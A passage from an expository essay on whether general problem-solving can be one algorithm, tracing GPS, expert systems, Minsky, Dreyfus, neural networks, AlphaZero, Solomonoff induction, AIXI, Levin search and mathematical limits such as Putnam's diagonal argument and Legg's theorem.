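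The same program solved small problems of nearly all these kinds, at a time when most programs did one thing. This is some evidence that general problem-solving is one procedure, since the program used the same cycle of comparing, choosing and setting subgoals for integration as for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. But the problems were easy, because Ernst and Newell wanted a wide range of problems rather than hard ones.

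They also had to encode each task by hand. Someone reading the river puzzle for the first time works out that the positions of the people and the boat matter and that the colour of the boat doesn't. The programmers gave GPS this information, along with the list of differences to look for, so they had arguably already done the hardest part. Simon evidently thought this part needed a program too. In the 1970s, he and John Hayes wrote UNDERSTAND, which turned a puzzle's written instructions into a form that a program like GPS could use.

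One of the eleven tasks has no solution. The city of Königsberg had seven bridges, and the problem is to find a walk that crosses each of them exactly once. GPS could only search for such a walk and fail to find it. Leonhard Euler had proved in the eighteenth century that none exists by counting the bridges that meet at each piece of land. All four pieces have an odd number of bridges, and such a walk is possible only if no more than two do. Euler solved the problem by describing it differently, but GPS could not change the description a programmer had given it.

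### Combinatorial explosion

GPS never solved problems of practical importance, largely because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. A problem with ten choices at every step and a twelve-step solution has 10¹² possible paths, so a computer that checks a million paths a second needs up to eleven and a half days. If the solution takes twenty-four steps, there are 10²⁴ paths, and the same computer could take more than twice the age of the universe. Researchers call this growth a combinatorial explosion.

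Means-ends analysis reduces the number of paths a program tries. If the differences rule out all but two of the ten operators at each step, a twelve-step problem has only 2¹² = 4,096 paths, which a computer can check almost instantly. But a sixty-step problem still has about 10¹⁸, which would take more than 36,000 years to check at a million a second. A better heuristic (a rule of thumb for choosing what to try) therefore makes longer problems solvable, but the number of paths still grows exponentially with the number of steps, unless the heuristic is so good that the program hardly ever needs to back up, as in the Tower of Hanoi with the right ranking of differences. Faster computers don't help much either, since with ten choices per step, a computer a thousand times faster gets only three steps further. Even in universal search, a theoretical method that tries all possible programs, the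 work grows exponentially with the length of the program it needs to find.

### Knowledge instead of method

Many researchers concluded that they had been working on the wrong part of the problem. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Edward Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat argued that a program must know a great deal about the world in which it operates to perform a complex task well. They called this the knowledge principle. A doctor, for example, uses her knowledge of which diagnoses fit the symptoms instead of searching through every possible diagnosis with a general method.

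Feigenbaum and others built "expert systems" on this principle by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules of thumb. The best-known example is MYCIN, a program from Stanford in the 1970s that recommended antibiotics using several hundred rules. Victor Yu and colleagues tested it in 1979 by asking eight specialists to judge treatment plans for ten patients with meningitis, without telling them who had written each plan. The specialists found 65% of MYCIN's plans acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for individual Stanford faculty members.

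MYCIN's success is good evidence that knowledge matters more than GPS's designers had hoped. But it's weaker evidence against a general method than it seems, because MYCIN had one too. The part of the program that chained rules together contained no medical knowledge. Its developers later removed the medical rules, named what was left EMYCIN (for "empty MYCIN"), and used it with a different set of rules to interpret lung function tests. So one short procedure worked in more than one field, but only after someone added a long list of facts. The knowledge principle therefore counts against the claim that general intelligence is compact, at least if the description includes the knowledge, but it doesn't show that each field needs its own procedure.

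Lenat and Feigenbaum also saw that expert systems were helpless outside their specialities. They proposed the "Breadth Hypothesis", that to behave intelligently in unexpected situations, a system must also be able to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies to specific knowledge from remote fields. Both abilities apply to any subject, so they bring back some general method. Lenat spent most of the rest of his life on Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. Over decades, Cyc accumulated millions of such statements, but it didn't produce a machine with the common sense of a person.

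### Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky of MIT, who had never expected intelligence to be simple, drew a more radical conclusion. In a passage quoted in a New York Review of Books review of a book by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Minsky says that AI researchers want to make machines intelligent and have no "prejudice toward making the system simple, biological, or humanoid". They would use ad hoc mechanisms where they had to. He hoped that experience with such systems would eventually lead to more economical designs.

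By the time Minsky published *The Society of Mind* in 1986, he thought the mind itself was a collection of ad hoc mechanisms, which he called agents, each too simple to be intelligent. His main example is a child playing with blocks. An agent called Builder makes towers only by switching on other agents that start the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks relies in turn on agents for finding a block, getting it and putting it in place, and those rely on agents for seeing, grasping and moving. Another agent, Wrecker, knocks towers down. When Builder and Wrecker conflict for too long, they weaken the agent above them, Play, and a rival such as Eat or Sleep may take over. No agent is in charge of all the others, and he wrote that the power of intelligence comes from its diversity and "not from any single, perfect principle".

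Minsky thus denies both that general problem-solving is one procedure and that it is short. But he isn't a pluralist in Oldenburg and colleagues' sense, because he thinks that programmers could write the agents and that a machine could run them. He is therefore a clear example of someone who expected machines to think but rejected the single-algorithm thesis. But his theory is mostly a sketch. GPS was specific enough to test, and people learned from its failures, while nobody has built a general problem-solver out of Minsky's agents. The blocks example also covers only a familiar activity. It is much less clear which agents would become active when a child faces something entirely new, and the dispatcher with 10,000 specialists had the same problem.

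### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon had set out a position in 1976 that can accommodate both lessons. They defined a physical symbol system as one that holds symbols, which are physical patterns such as marks on paper or voltages in a chip. It combines the symbols into expressions and has processes that turn expressions into new ones. Every ordinary computer is a physical symbol system. They hypothesised that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence.

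The hypothesis is compatible with both the knowledge principle and the society of mind, because rules about antibiotics are expressions and a symbol system could run all of Minsky's agents. But it can accommodate these rival ideas only because it is much weaker than the single-algorithm thesis. It identifies a kind of machine that can be intelligent but doesn't specify which program the machine has to run. Newell and Simon did add that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search, which comes closer to naming a procedure, but "search" covers many algorithms.

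Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wrote that a program, taken as a theory of behaviour, is highly specific. It describes one organism in one class of situations, and it has to change when either of them changes. They expected different programs to share a set of parts, but they never claimed that all thinking was one program. Twelve years later, Simon and Newell reported that one set of elementary processes was accounting for behaviour on a widening range of tasks. That claim is compatible with many different programs built from the same processes.

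Newell later sought a more unified approach. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), he came to focus on the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept his early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind, and in his last decade this work centred on a system called Soar. Laird and Rosenbloom, who built Soar with him, present his whole career as the pursuit of a single question about the nature of the mind in *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992).

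Soar runs one fixed cycle whatever the task. When its rules don't determine what to do next, which is called an "impasse", Soar automatically sets up a subgoal to resolve the impasse, usually by search. It then stores the result as a new rule so that it doesn't have to search next time. Soar can therefore learn, which GPS couldn't. It also gives a reasonable sense in which general intelligence might be a single algorithm: a small permanent core that accumulates a large body of knowledge. But researchers still had to describe most new tasks to Soar by hand, so the core didn't provide all of general problem-solving.

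### Dreyfus on Plato

Hubert Dreyfus thought that all these researchers shared a 2,400-year-old mistake. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets a religious expert who is prosecuting his own father for murder and is confident that this is pious. Socrates asks him what makes all pious actions pious. Euthyphro offers an example, as experts often do, and Socrates says he wants the general standard. Euthyphro tries several and can't defend any of them.

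Dreyfus (1998) reads Socrates as asking for the rules that separate the pious from the impious. On his reading, Plato explained Euthyphro's failure to state them by supposing that people have such rules but forgot them when their souls entered their bodies, and that philosophy can recover them. AI researchers, Dreyfus says, are looking for the same lost rules. Feigenbaum's interviews with specialists do look a lot like Socrates' conversations. Dreyfus's *The socratic and platonic basis of cognitivism* (1988) traces the idea from Plato through Hobbes, Descartes and Leibniz to Newell and Simon, who turned it into a research programme. In its account, Plato's contribution was to require strict rules that don't depend on background understanding people take for granted.

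Dreyfus thinks that experts don't follow rules at all. Beginners do need them. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor names, but an experienced driver does what the situation calls for. Rules also lead to a regress. "Slow down on a wet road" has exceptions, and a driver who needed a rule to recognise them would need another rule for applying that one, so at some point the driver has to see what matters without a rule.

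The history is less tidy than Dreyfus makes it. Socrates asks what piety is, and the answer needn't be a procedure for detecting it. For example, a number greater than 1 is prime if only 1 and itself divide it, but mathematicians have many methods for testing whether a large number is prime. In Marr's terms, Socrates wants a description of the problem, while GPS was a procedure. Someone could also accept Dreyfus's genealogy and still think Plato was right about the rules. Most people can't state the grammar of their own language, but their brains may still use one.

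The regress is a serious difficulty for rules that someone has to interpret, but a computer doesn't interpret its instructions. A Turing machine does what its table specifies, so the regress stops there. The remaining difficulty is practical, because people who write rules about wet roads will never think of all the exceptions. Dreyfus had good evidence for this from the history of AI, and Cyc later supplied more.

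Some of Dreyfus's opponents preferred to argue about results. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, headed one section "Computers Can't Play Chess" and the next "Nor Can Dreyfus". Dreyfus had lost to a chess program the year before. He and his brother Stuart, an engineer, still argued in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* that explicit rules couldn't even produce expert systems as good as human experts. MYCIN's trial was some evidence against that. Much better evidence came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to 200 million positions a second and scoring them with criteria that people had largely written and tuned. Deep Blue didn't play the way Kasparov did, so Dreyfus could still be right about human experts. Chess also suits explicit rules unusually well, since nothing outside the board matters.

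### Skill without stated rules

Even if Dreyfus's argument succeeds, it applies only to explicit rules, as his own writings show. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe a second school of AI, as old as Newell and Simon's, that used computers to model the brain. It took learning rather than problem-solving as its paradigm of intelligence, and used statistics rather than logic. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* treats this school's neural networks as a new approach. Yet a neural network on a computer is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, even though it contains no explicit rule such as "if the road is wet, slow down". It multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order, which a patient person could do on paper.

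People who build learning systems can therefore accept much of what Dreyfus says about expertise and deny that it counts against machines. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland gave them an early example, a small network that learned the past tenses of English verbs from samples. At one stage it added "-ed" to irregular verbs that it had previously got right, as children do when they say "goed", although it contained no rule about "-ed". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out that this stage depended on the researchers' abruptly changing the mix of verbs, and that the network produced some past tenses no child would, such as "membled" for "mailed". Their criticism seriously weakened the network as a model of children, but the network still showed that a program can behave roughly as if it followed a rule without having the rule written into it.

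The brothers also objected that a network may learn to group things in ways that no human would. They told of an army that trained a network to spot tanks among trees. It did very well, but then someone noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without, so the network had learned to tell sunshine from cloud. The story is probably a legend, but networks do make mistakes of this kind. The brothers concluded that a network would have to share human needs and a human body to generalise as people do. Defenders of learning systems reply that more varied data removes many such errors, and they can point to language models, which answer a wide range of everyday questions of the sort Lenat's team tried to prepare for by hand. Sutton's bitter lesson is a general version of this reply.

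Learning has also changed how a general method can deal with combinatorial explosion. A typical turn in Go offers around 250 legal moves, too many to search exhaustively, and strong players often can't explain why a move looks right. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It still searches through possible moves, but a neural network estimates which ones are worth considering and who is winning. These estimates do the job of the differences and rankings that programmers had to write for GPS. DeepMind used the same learning method and search for all three games, but it had to train a separate network for each.

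## Can an ideal general problem-solver be defined mathematically?

GPS and AlphaZero had to work within the limits of real computers. Some mathematicians have instead asked what a perfect general problem-solver would do with unlimited computing time. The most developed answer is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It combines a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 with a rule for choosing actions.

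### Solomonoff induction

Suppose the first 1,000 digits of a sequence alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0. To predict the next digit, Solomonoff's method uses every program that prints those 1,000 digits and then prints more. A program of n bits has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin n times. The method compares the total weight of the programs that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1.

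If a 20-bit program prints 01 over and over and a 1,000-bit program contains a literal copy of the digits, both fit the data perfectly. Their weights are 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the short program counts for 2⁹⁸⁰ times as much, or roughly 10²⁹⁵. A more serious alternative prints 01 five hundred times and then only 1s. It has to contain the number 500 and an instruction to switch, so it might be 40 bits long. Its weight is still only about a millionth of the 20-bit program's, so 0 is by far the better bet for the next digit.

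The method gives shorter programs more weight, which makes it a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. The length of the shortest program that produces an object is called the object's Kolmogorov complexity. If a 20-bit program generates the sequence, someone who always predicts the digit with the greater total weight will make at most 20 mistakes, however long the sequence is. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and each mistake eliminates at least half of what is left. The true program is never eliminated, so the total can't fall below that program's weight of 2⁻²⁰, which allows only 20 halvings.

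Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that this method is optimal in the sense that no other makes fewer mistakes on average over all computable environments. The average has to give simple environments more weight, because the No Free Lunch theorems imply that no predictor beats any other when all possible sequences count equally.

The length of a program also depends on the universal machine that runs it, called the reference machine. This matters little for prediction, because any universal machine can imitate any other with a fixed interpreter. If the interpreter takes 300 bits, changing machines adds at most 300 bits to a program's length and so leads to at most 300 more mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that prediction works in this sense for any reference machine.

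### AIXI

Solving problems takes more than prediction, because an agent's actions affect what happens next. In Hutter's theory, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the environment as a Turing machine that reads the agent's actions from one tape and writes observations and rewards on another. The agent doesn't know which Turing machine it is dealing with. At step t, if m is the last step that matters, AIXI chooses its action by this equation:

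```
a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m} 2^(−length(q))
```

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- U is the reference machine, and each program q is a hypothesis about the environment. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly the percepts e₁ to eₘ. Programs that got the past wrong contribute nothing. This is Solomonoff induction, with actions as an extra input.
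- The bracket (rₜ + … + rₘ) is the total reward from now until the last step.
- Each Σ before the bracket adds up the possible percepts at one step, which the agent doesn't control. Each max picks the best action at one step, which it does control. The calculation works backwards from the last step to the present.
- The argmax at the front picks the action with the highest resulting value.

For example, suppose AIXI has two buttons and only two programs fit its experience so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Both predict a reward of 0.3 for each press of the left button. For the right button, the shorter program predicts 0 and the longer one predicts 1. With one press remaining, AIXI chooses the left button, because 0.3 exceeds the right button's expected reward of 0.2. With ten presses remaining,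 it tries the right button first. If that gives a reward, AIXI can keep pressing it for a total of 10, and if not, it can switch to the left button and collect 2.7. The expected total is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.7 = 4.16, compared with 3 for pressing the left button every time. Hutter didn't need a separate rule for when to experiment, because AIXI maximizes the expected total and so experiments whenever that raises it.

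Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, use "optimal" to mean that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. Another agent could still do better in a particular environment, for example by happening to press the right button from the start. If a Turing machine can simulate every physical process, as most scientists believe, these environments include every situation that could physically arise.

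*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that the theory can do without rewards, which may seem a narrow way to represent every goal. One can instead assign a value to each whole history of actions and observations. There is still a best way to act as long as the value is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make little difference to it.

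### A universal measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter turned AIXI into a scale on which to measure any agent. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent π scores

```
Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)
```

where μ ranges over all computable environments, K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, and V(π, μ) is the reward that π can expect in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Even AIXI can't score exactly 1, because some environments never give any reward, whatever the agent does.

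The measure is exact and applies to any agent, however it works, but it doesn't fit ordinary ideas of intelligence very well. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A board game with a competent opponent could easily take that many bits, so an agent could play it terribly and its score would barely drop. Complicated environments matter to the score only because there are so many of them.

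A table of stored actions can also score as close to AIXI as one likes. Leike and Hutter prove this with a table that lists what AIXI would do for the first k steps. Their version of the measure gives less weight to later rewards, so if k is large, rewards after step k contribute very little. Like Choi's table of conversations, such a table would be impossibly big for any useful k. But the proof means that the score measures only performance and would not, in principle, distinguish a general procedure from a list of answers.

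In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six definitions, including the one based on reward, and prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. AIXI's equation has parts for both prediction and benefit, so the two approaches may be more similar than they seem.

### Searching for the fastest program

AIXI's definition doesn't account for how much computation it needs. Leonid Levin had already proved a result about computing time in 1973, for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding two whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051 (83 and 97). Levin's universal search runs every possible program, gives shorter programs more time, and checks whatever they print. In round n, each program of length L ≤ n bits runs for 2ⁿ⁻ᴸ steps, so each extra bit halves a program's running time.

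A program of 40 bits therefore gets about one part in 2⁴⁰ of the total time. If it can find the answer in a second, universal search takes about 2⁴⁰ seconds, or roughly 35,000 years, plus the time for checking answers. Levin showed that this factor of a trillion stays the same however hard the problem is. If some 40-bit program can factor numbers of any size, universal search can too, at most about a trillion times slower. Universal search is "optimal" in the sense that its running time is within a constant factor of that of the best program for the problem, even if nobody knows what that program is.

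Hutter replaced the enormous factor with a small one in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. His algorithm needs a program that already solves the problem correctly, however slowly. For the Königsberg puzzle that defeated GPS, this could be a program that tries every order of crossing the bridges. The algorithm searches all the proofs in a formal system of mathematics for one that shows another program always gives the same answer as the supplied program, and does so within a stated time. Eventually it will find such a proof for a program based on Euler's method of counting bridges. It divides its time between searching for proofs, working out which of the programs it has found is fastest for the case at hand, and running that program.

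*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the total time as proportional to

```
5·t(x) + d·time_t(x) + c
```

where t(x) is the proven time limit of the faster program on input x, time_t(x) is the time needed to work out that limit, and d and c are constants. For a large enough input, usually only the first term matters, and the algorithm is about five times slower than the best program that anyone could prove correct and fast. That is what "fastest" means in Hutter's title. He had to restrict the claim to provable programs partly because of Blum's speed-up theorem, which says that for some problems there is no fastest program, since every program has a faster one.

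The constant c makes the algorithm useless in practice because it includes the time to search through all shorter proofs. A proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, comes after roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Trying every order of crossing the bridges in any city would take less time than finding Euler's method this way.

Hutter also concluded that a program can be both short and fast on large inputs, though one might expect fast programs to be long because they need clever tricks. Adding the proof search to the shortest program that solves a problem makes it only slightly longer. For large inputs, the resulting program is nearly as fast as any program with a provable time limit.

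Both methods solve well-defined problems, and someone has to define them. Levin's search needs a way to check answers, and Hutter's algorithm needs a slow but correct solution. For a task such as moving an elderly parent to another country, writing either one would be most of the work. AIXI doesn't need a description of its environment, but someone still has to decide what counts as a reward.

### When the choice of machine matters

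Solomonoff's method makes only a limited number of extra mistakes when the reference machine is changed, but Leike and Hutter found that the change can ruin AIXI. One of their machines makes every action equally good. In the simplest case, the agent presses one of two buttons, once. Every program begins with an extra bit. If the bit is 0, the rest of the program receives the agent's choice unchanged, and if it is 1, left and right are swapped. For every program that rewards the left button, another program of the same length therefore rewards the right one, so AIXI has no reason to prefer either. A similar method works for any fixed number of steps, but it fails if the agent cares about what happens afterwards.

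Another machine makes AIXI stick to any chosen computable policy, such as always pressing the left button. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. AIXI starts by assigning a high probability to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent presses left, but gives no further reward once the agent presses anything else. If the machine's threshold is 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, AIXI values any departure from the policy at less than 0.01, so it never presses right as long as it expects more than that from pressing left. It never discovers that the punishment isn't real, because the punishing environment looks exactly like an ordinary one to an agent that always presses left.

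Leike and Hutter consider a task in which the agent earns 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, and a policy that gets every third digit right. A dogmatic AIXI would follow the policy and earn a third of the available reward, while guessing at random would earn half. If AIXI cared only about the next reward, it would do well, because a threat about the future would make no difference to it. With a threshold of 0.001, the bad machine needs at most ten extra bits to imitate a good one. Those bits would make almost no difference to a predictor, which sees the right answer whatever it guessed, but they can matter a great deal to an agent, which learns nothing about the actions it never tries.

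The same problem affects the measure of intelligence. Depending on the reference machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, or an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Hutter had also proved that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one, but Leike and Hutter show that this property is trivial because every agent has it. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

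One reply is that these machines are contrived and a natural one would cause no trouble. This is plausible, but nobody has managed to define a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to do so using how easily universal machines simulate each other, and proved that his approach gives no answer. One could allow only machines that can simulate some standard machine with a short interpreter, but then someone has to choose the standard.

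Another reply is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts on it for a while, can reduce the problem. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp approaches the best possible average performance on any reference machine, but to do so it must sometimes take actions that it estimates are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by entering a trap it can never leave, because even the best possible performance there is poor.

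A defender of AIXI can still say that people rely on prior assumptions too, and that evolution gave them fairly good ones. Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest training machines on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This answer is reasonable, but a defender who gives it concedes part of Lenat and Feigenbaum's knowledge principle, because an agent's performance depends on the assumptions it starts with as well as on the equation for using them.

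### Negarestani on induction

The philosopher Reza Negarestani rejects the whole approach in an essay for Glass Bead. He thinks that AGI researchers who follow Solomonoff and Hutter equate general intelligence with induction, the extrapolation of past patterns to new cases, and that induction alone can't support general intelligence.

Negarestani's argument begins with David Hume, who asked what justifies people in expecting the future to be like the past. Logic doesn't justify it, because the future could be different without contradiction. Past success doesn't either, because using it as evidence assumes that the future will be like the past. Negarestani adds that the problem extends to memory, using Bertrand Russell's example of a world that came into existence five minutes ago, full of people who "remember" a past that never happened.

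He then turns to Nelson Goodman's word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and first observed before a certain date, say 2050, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, yet the two descriptions lead to opposite predictions about emeralds found after 2050. Goodman argued that "green" seems simpler than "grue" only because our language lets us define it without mentioning a date. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green".

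Solomonoff's method treats "grue" like the program that switches to 1s after the thousandth digit, because the switch takes extra bits to specify. Goodman's speakers of "grue" correspond to a different reference machine, on which "grue" is the shorter hypothesis. This does limited harm to prediction, since the speakers would be surprised by green emeralds in 2050, make a few more mistakes and then change their minds. Leike and Hutter's results are much more serious, because a dogmatic agent may never make the observation that would correct it.

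Negarestani also thinks the defence of simplicity is circular. Solomonoff proved that his predictors work, but the proof assumes that the data come from a computable source. According to Negarestani, it shows only that predictors which assume computability are reliable if computability holds. He is right that this doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction. But computability is a weak assumption compared with those of most scientific theories, and a conditional guarantee can still be useful. Hume's problem also applies to humans, who solve problems without having answered it, so it can't show that machines won't.

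Negarestani argues that general intelligence combines induction with deduction and abduction (inventing explanations), and must know when to look for simplicity. He draws on Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. AIXI seems to manage without this variety of methods, but only because it has unlimited resources. For instance, it never has to invent a hypothesis because it starts with all of them. Goertzel (2021) is much more optimistic about AGI than Negarestani, but he also thinks that limited resources make a difference. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* describes ideal agents of this kind as simple but physically infeasible, and argues that a real system needs several kinds of learning, so that when one gets stuck, another can help. If so, even people who accept AIXI as the ideal should expect a real AGI to have many parts.

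### From the equation to working programs

No computer can run AIXI, because using its equation requires knowing which programs produce the agent's experience so far, and no general method can determine whether a program that has printed nothing yet ever will. AIXI also can't model itself, because its hypotheses include only computable environments and it isn't computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a version of the theory in which the environment can contain other universal agents.

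Genewein and colleagues reply that some algorithms approach AIXI more closely as they get more computing power. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits for engines without providing a design for one. But they admit that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily in intelligence. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. It too depends on the reference machine. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes one on which AIXItl never takes any action.

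In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, built an approximation that ran on an ordinary computer. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent ones. They also replaced the full calculation of future rewards with a random sample of possible futures. The same program learned several games from experience, without being given the rules. In rock-paper-scissors, it could learn to exploit an opponent that always played rock again after winning with rock. This is better evidence for a general method than GPS provided, because nobody had to list the differences and operators for each game. But the games were tiny, and someone still had to encode the observations and rewards.

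*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a procedure called AIQI. It directly predicts the total reward for each action over a fixed number of steps, without modelling the environment or planning ahead as AIXI does. It nearly always takes the action with the highest prediction, and otherwise acts at random so that it keeps exploring.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's expected future reward eventually gets within any chosen margin of the best still attainable. No agent that always acts the same way in the same circumstances, including AIXI, can do this for margins below a quarter. The proof assumes that one of AIQI's hypotheses correctly describes the results of its own behaviour, even though that behaviour depends on the hypotheses. The known way to satisfy this condition uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. AIXI also has advantages. Suppose an agent watches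 someone who often starts a task that brings a high reward if completed, but nearly always botches the last part. AIQI may learn only that starting the task brings little reward, while an agent that models its environment, as AIXI does, can learn that finishing it would bring a high one.

Kim and Lee also compared a computable version of AIQI with Veness and colleagues' agent on rock-paper-scissors, a poker game with three cards, and a grid of sixteen squares. AIQI earned more reward in all three for the same computing time. But it made decisions much faster and so got many more turns, and Kim and Lee had to cut back the older agent's planning on the grid to keep the running time manageable. With far more computing, the older agent can play all three games optimally.

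Another approach trains a neural network to imitate Solomonoff induction instead of calculating it. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), DeepMind researchers ran random programs on a universal machine and trained networks to predict their output. Larger networks predicted better, and some of what they learned carried over to sequences from other sources. They were still far from Solomonoff's ideal because they had learned only from programs that were short and quick enough to run.

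Genewein and colleagues think this work helps explain the success of large language models. Training a big network to predict text from the internet may roughly approximate Solomonoff's method, and adding planning would bring it closer to AIXI. They call these arguments incomplete and acknowledge that the theory has not been the main source of progress in AI. Many different procedures can also make predictions, so it remains unclear whether a network that predicts well does anything like weighing programs by their length.

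### How much of the thesis the mathematics supports

The existence claim has the most support. AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure describe general problem-solving without reference to neurons or chips, and they are precise enough for people to prove theorems about them. The descriptions vary with the choice of reference machine, but none depends on a physical material.

AIXI supports the idea of a single algorithm of thought less than it first seems to. In Marr's terms, its equation describes the problem, which is to maximise expected reward in an unknown environment. AIQI uses a very different procedure, with different strengths, and can also come close to the best possible reward in every environment it covers. So general problem-solving doesn't have to be one procedure, even in a theory that ignores limits on computation.

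The definition of AIXI fits on one line, but a working approximation need not be compact. Legg proved that a computable predictor must be complicated if it is to learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity. AIXI is also not portable at all.

Levin's search is a better example of the single-algorithm thesis than AIXI. It is one short procedure, any computer with enough memory can run it, and it returns only correct answers as long as the check on them is sound. A researcher who accepted the first four claims for problems with checkable answers could cite it as proof. But it is too slow to use, and every known way of making it fast enough involves building in knowledge about which programs to try first.

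## Do mathematical limits rule out a single general algorithm?

Levin's search can solve any problem that some program can solve, as long as there is a way to check the answer. But a forecaster can't check a prediction while it is still useful, and no program can learn to predict everything. Critics cite this result and several other mathematical ones against AGI. Most of these results limit many algorithms working together as much as they limit one, so they have less bearing on the single-algorithm thesis than critics suppose.

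### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. For any program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit, someone with a copy of the program can construct a sequence on which the program is always wrong. They run the program, write down the opposite of its prediction, and repeat this for each new digit. Another program could follow the same steps, so the sequence is computable.

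Suppose the program predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. It first predicts 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then predicts 1, so the next digit is 0. That makes a tie, so it predicts 0 and the next digit is 1. The program gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong, even though 101010… is an obvious pattern. A better program could predict that each digit will match the one two places earlier, and guess 0 for the first two. It makes only one mistake on 101010…, but it is wrong about every digit of 11001100…. A third program could learn both patterns, but another sequence would make it wrong about every digit too.

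Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, explains that random guessing doesn't solve the problem. If a program tosses coins to choose its predictions, an opponent can estimate the probability of each prediction and make the less likely digit the next one in the sequence. The program then does no better than chance. The argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff's method, but only because no program can carry that method out.

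The argument rules out any program that eventually learns every computable sequence, whether it contains one algorithm or many. The 10,000 specialists and their dispatcher together make up one program, and an opponent with a copy of it could defeat it in the same way. If a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, the argument applies to people as well.

It is also unclear how often the limit matters. The sequence that defeats a simple program may be a common pattern, as in the example, but a sophisticated program may fail only on a sequence that nobody would meet outside a contest. The weather doesn't depend on what a forecaster predicts, whereas an opponent with a copy of someone's rock-paper-scissors program could work out each move in advance and win every round.

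Against Professional Philosophy's *Artificial, But Not Intelligent* draws a much stronger conclusion from the same kind of argument. A learning algorithm turns each set of training data into a program, so one can number all the programs it could produce. One can then define a function whose value at each number n is one more than program n's output for n. This function is computable, but it differs from every program on the list, so the learning algorithm can never produce it. The essay defines general intelligence as the ability to discover any computable regularity in any data, and concludes that no algorithm can have it.

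That does follow from the definition, but people probably don't have this ability either. The essay claims that people go beyond algorithms because they do mathematics and write software, and no general algorithm exists for either. But nobody can prove every true theorem or find every bug. People succeed in some cases and fail in others, and so do programs. The essay also allows that engineers might build a non-algorithmic AGI, but says it would probably be slow. An intelligence that goes beyond every known method can't use known regularities to narrow its search, so it faces the same combinatorial explosion as GPS.

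### Legg's theorem

Legg showed that every predictor fails on some sequence only slightly more complicated than the predictor itself. The program that generates this sequence consists of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its output. If those instructions take 100 bits, a predictor of 1,000 bits fails on some sequence that a program of 1,100 bits can generate. A predictor able to learn every sequence with a program of up to a million bits must therefore be almost a million bits long. Legg counts a sequence as learned once the predictor stops making mistakes, however long that takes. The theorem holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data.

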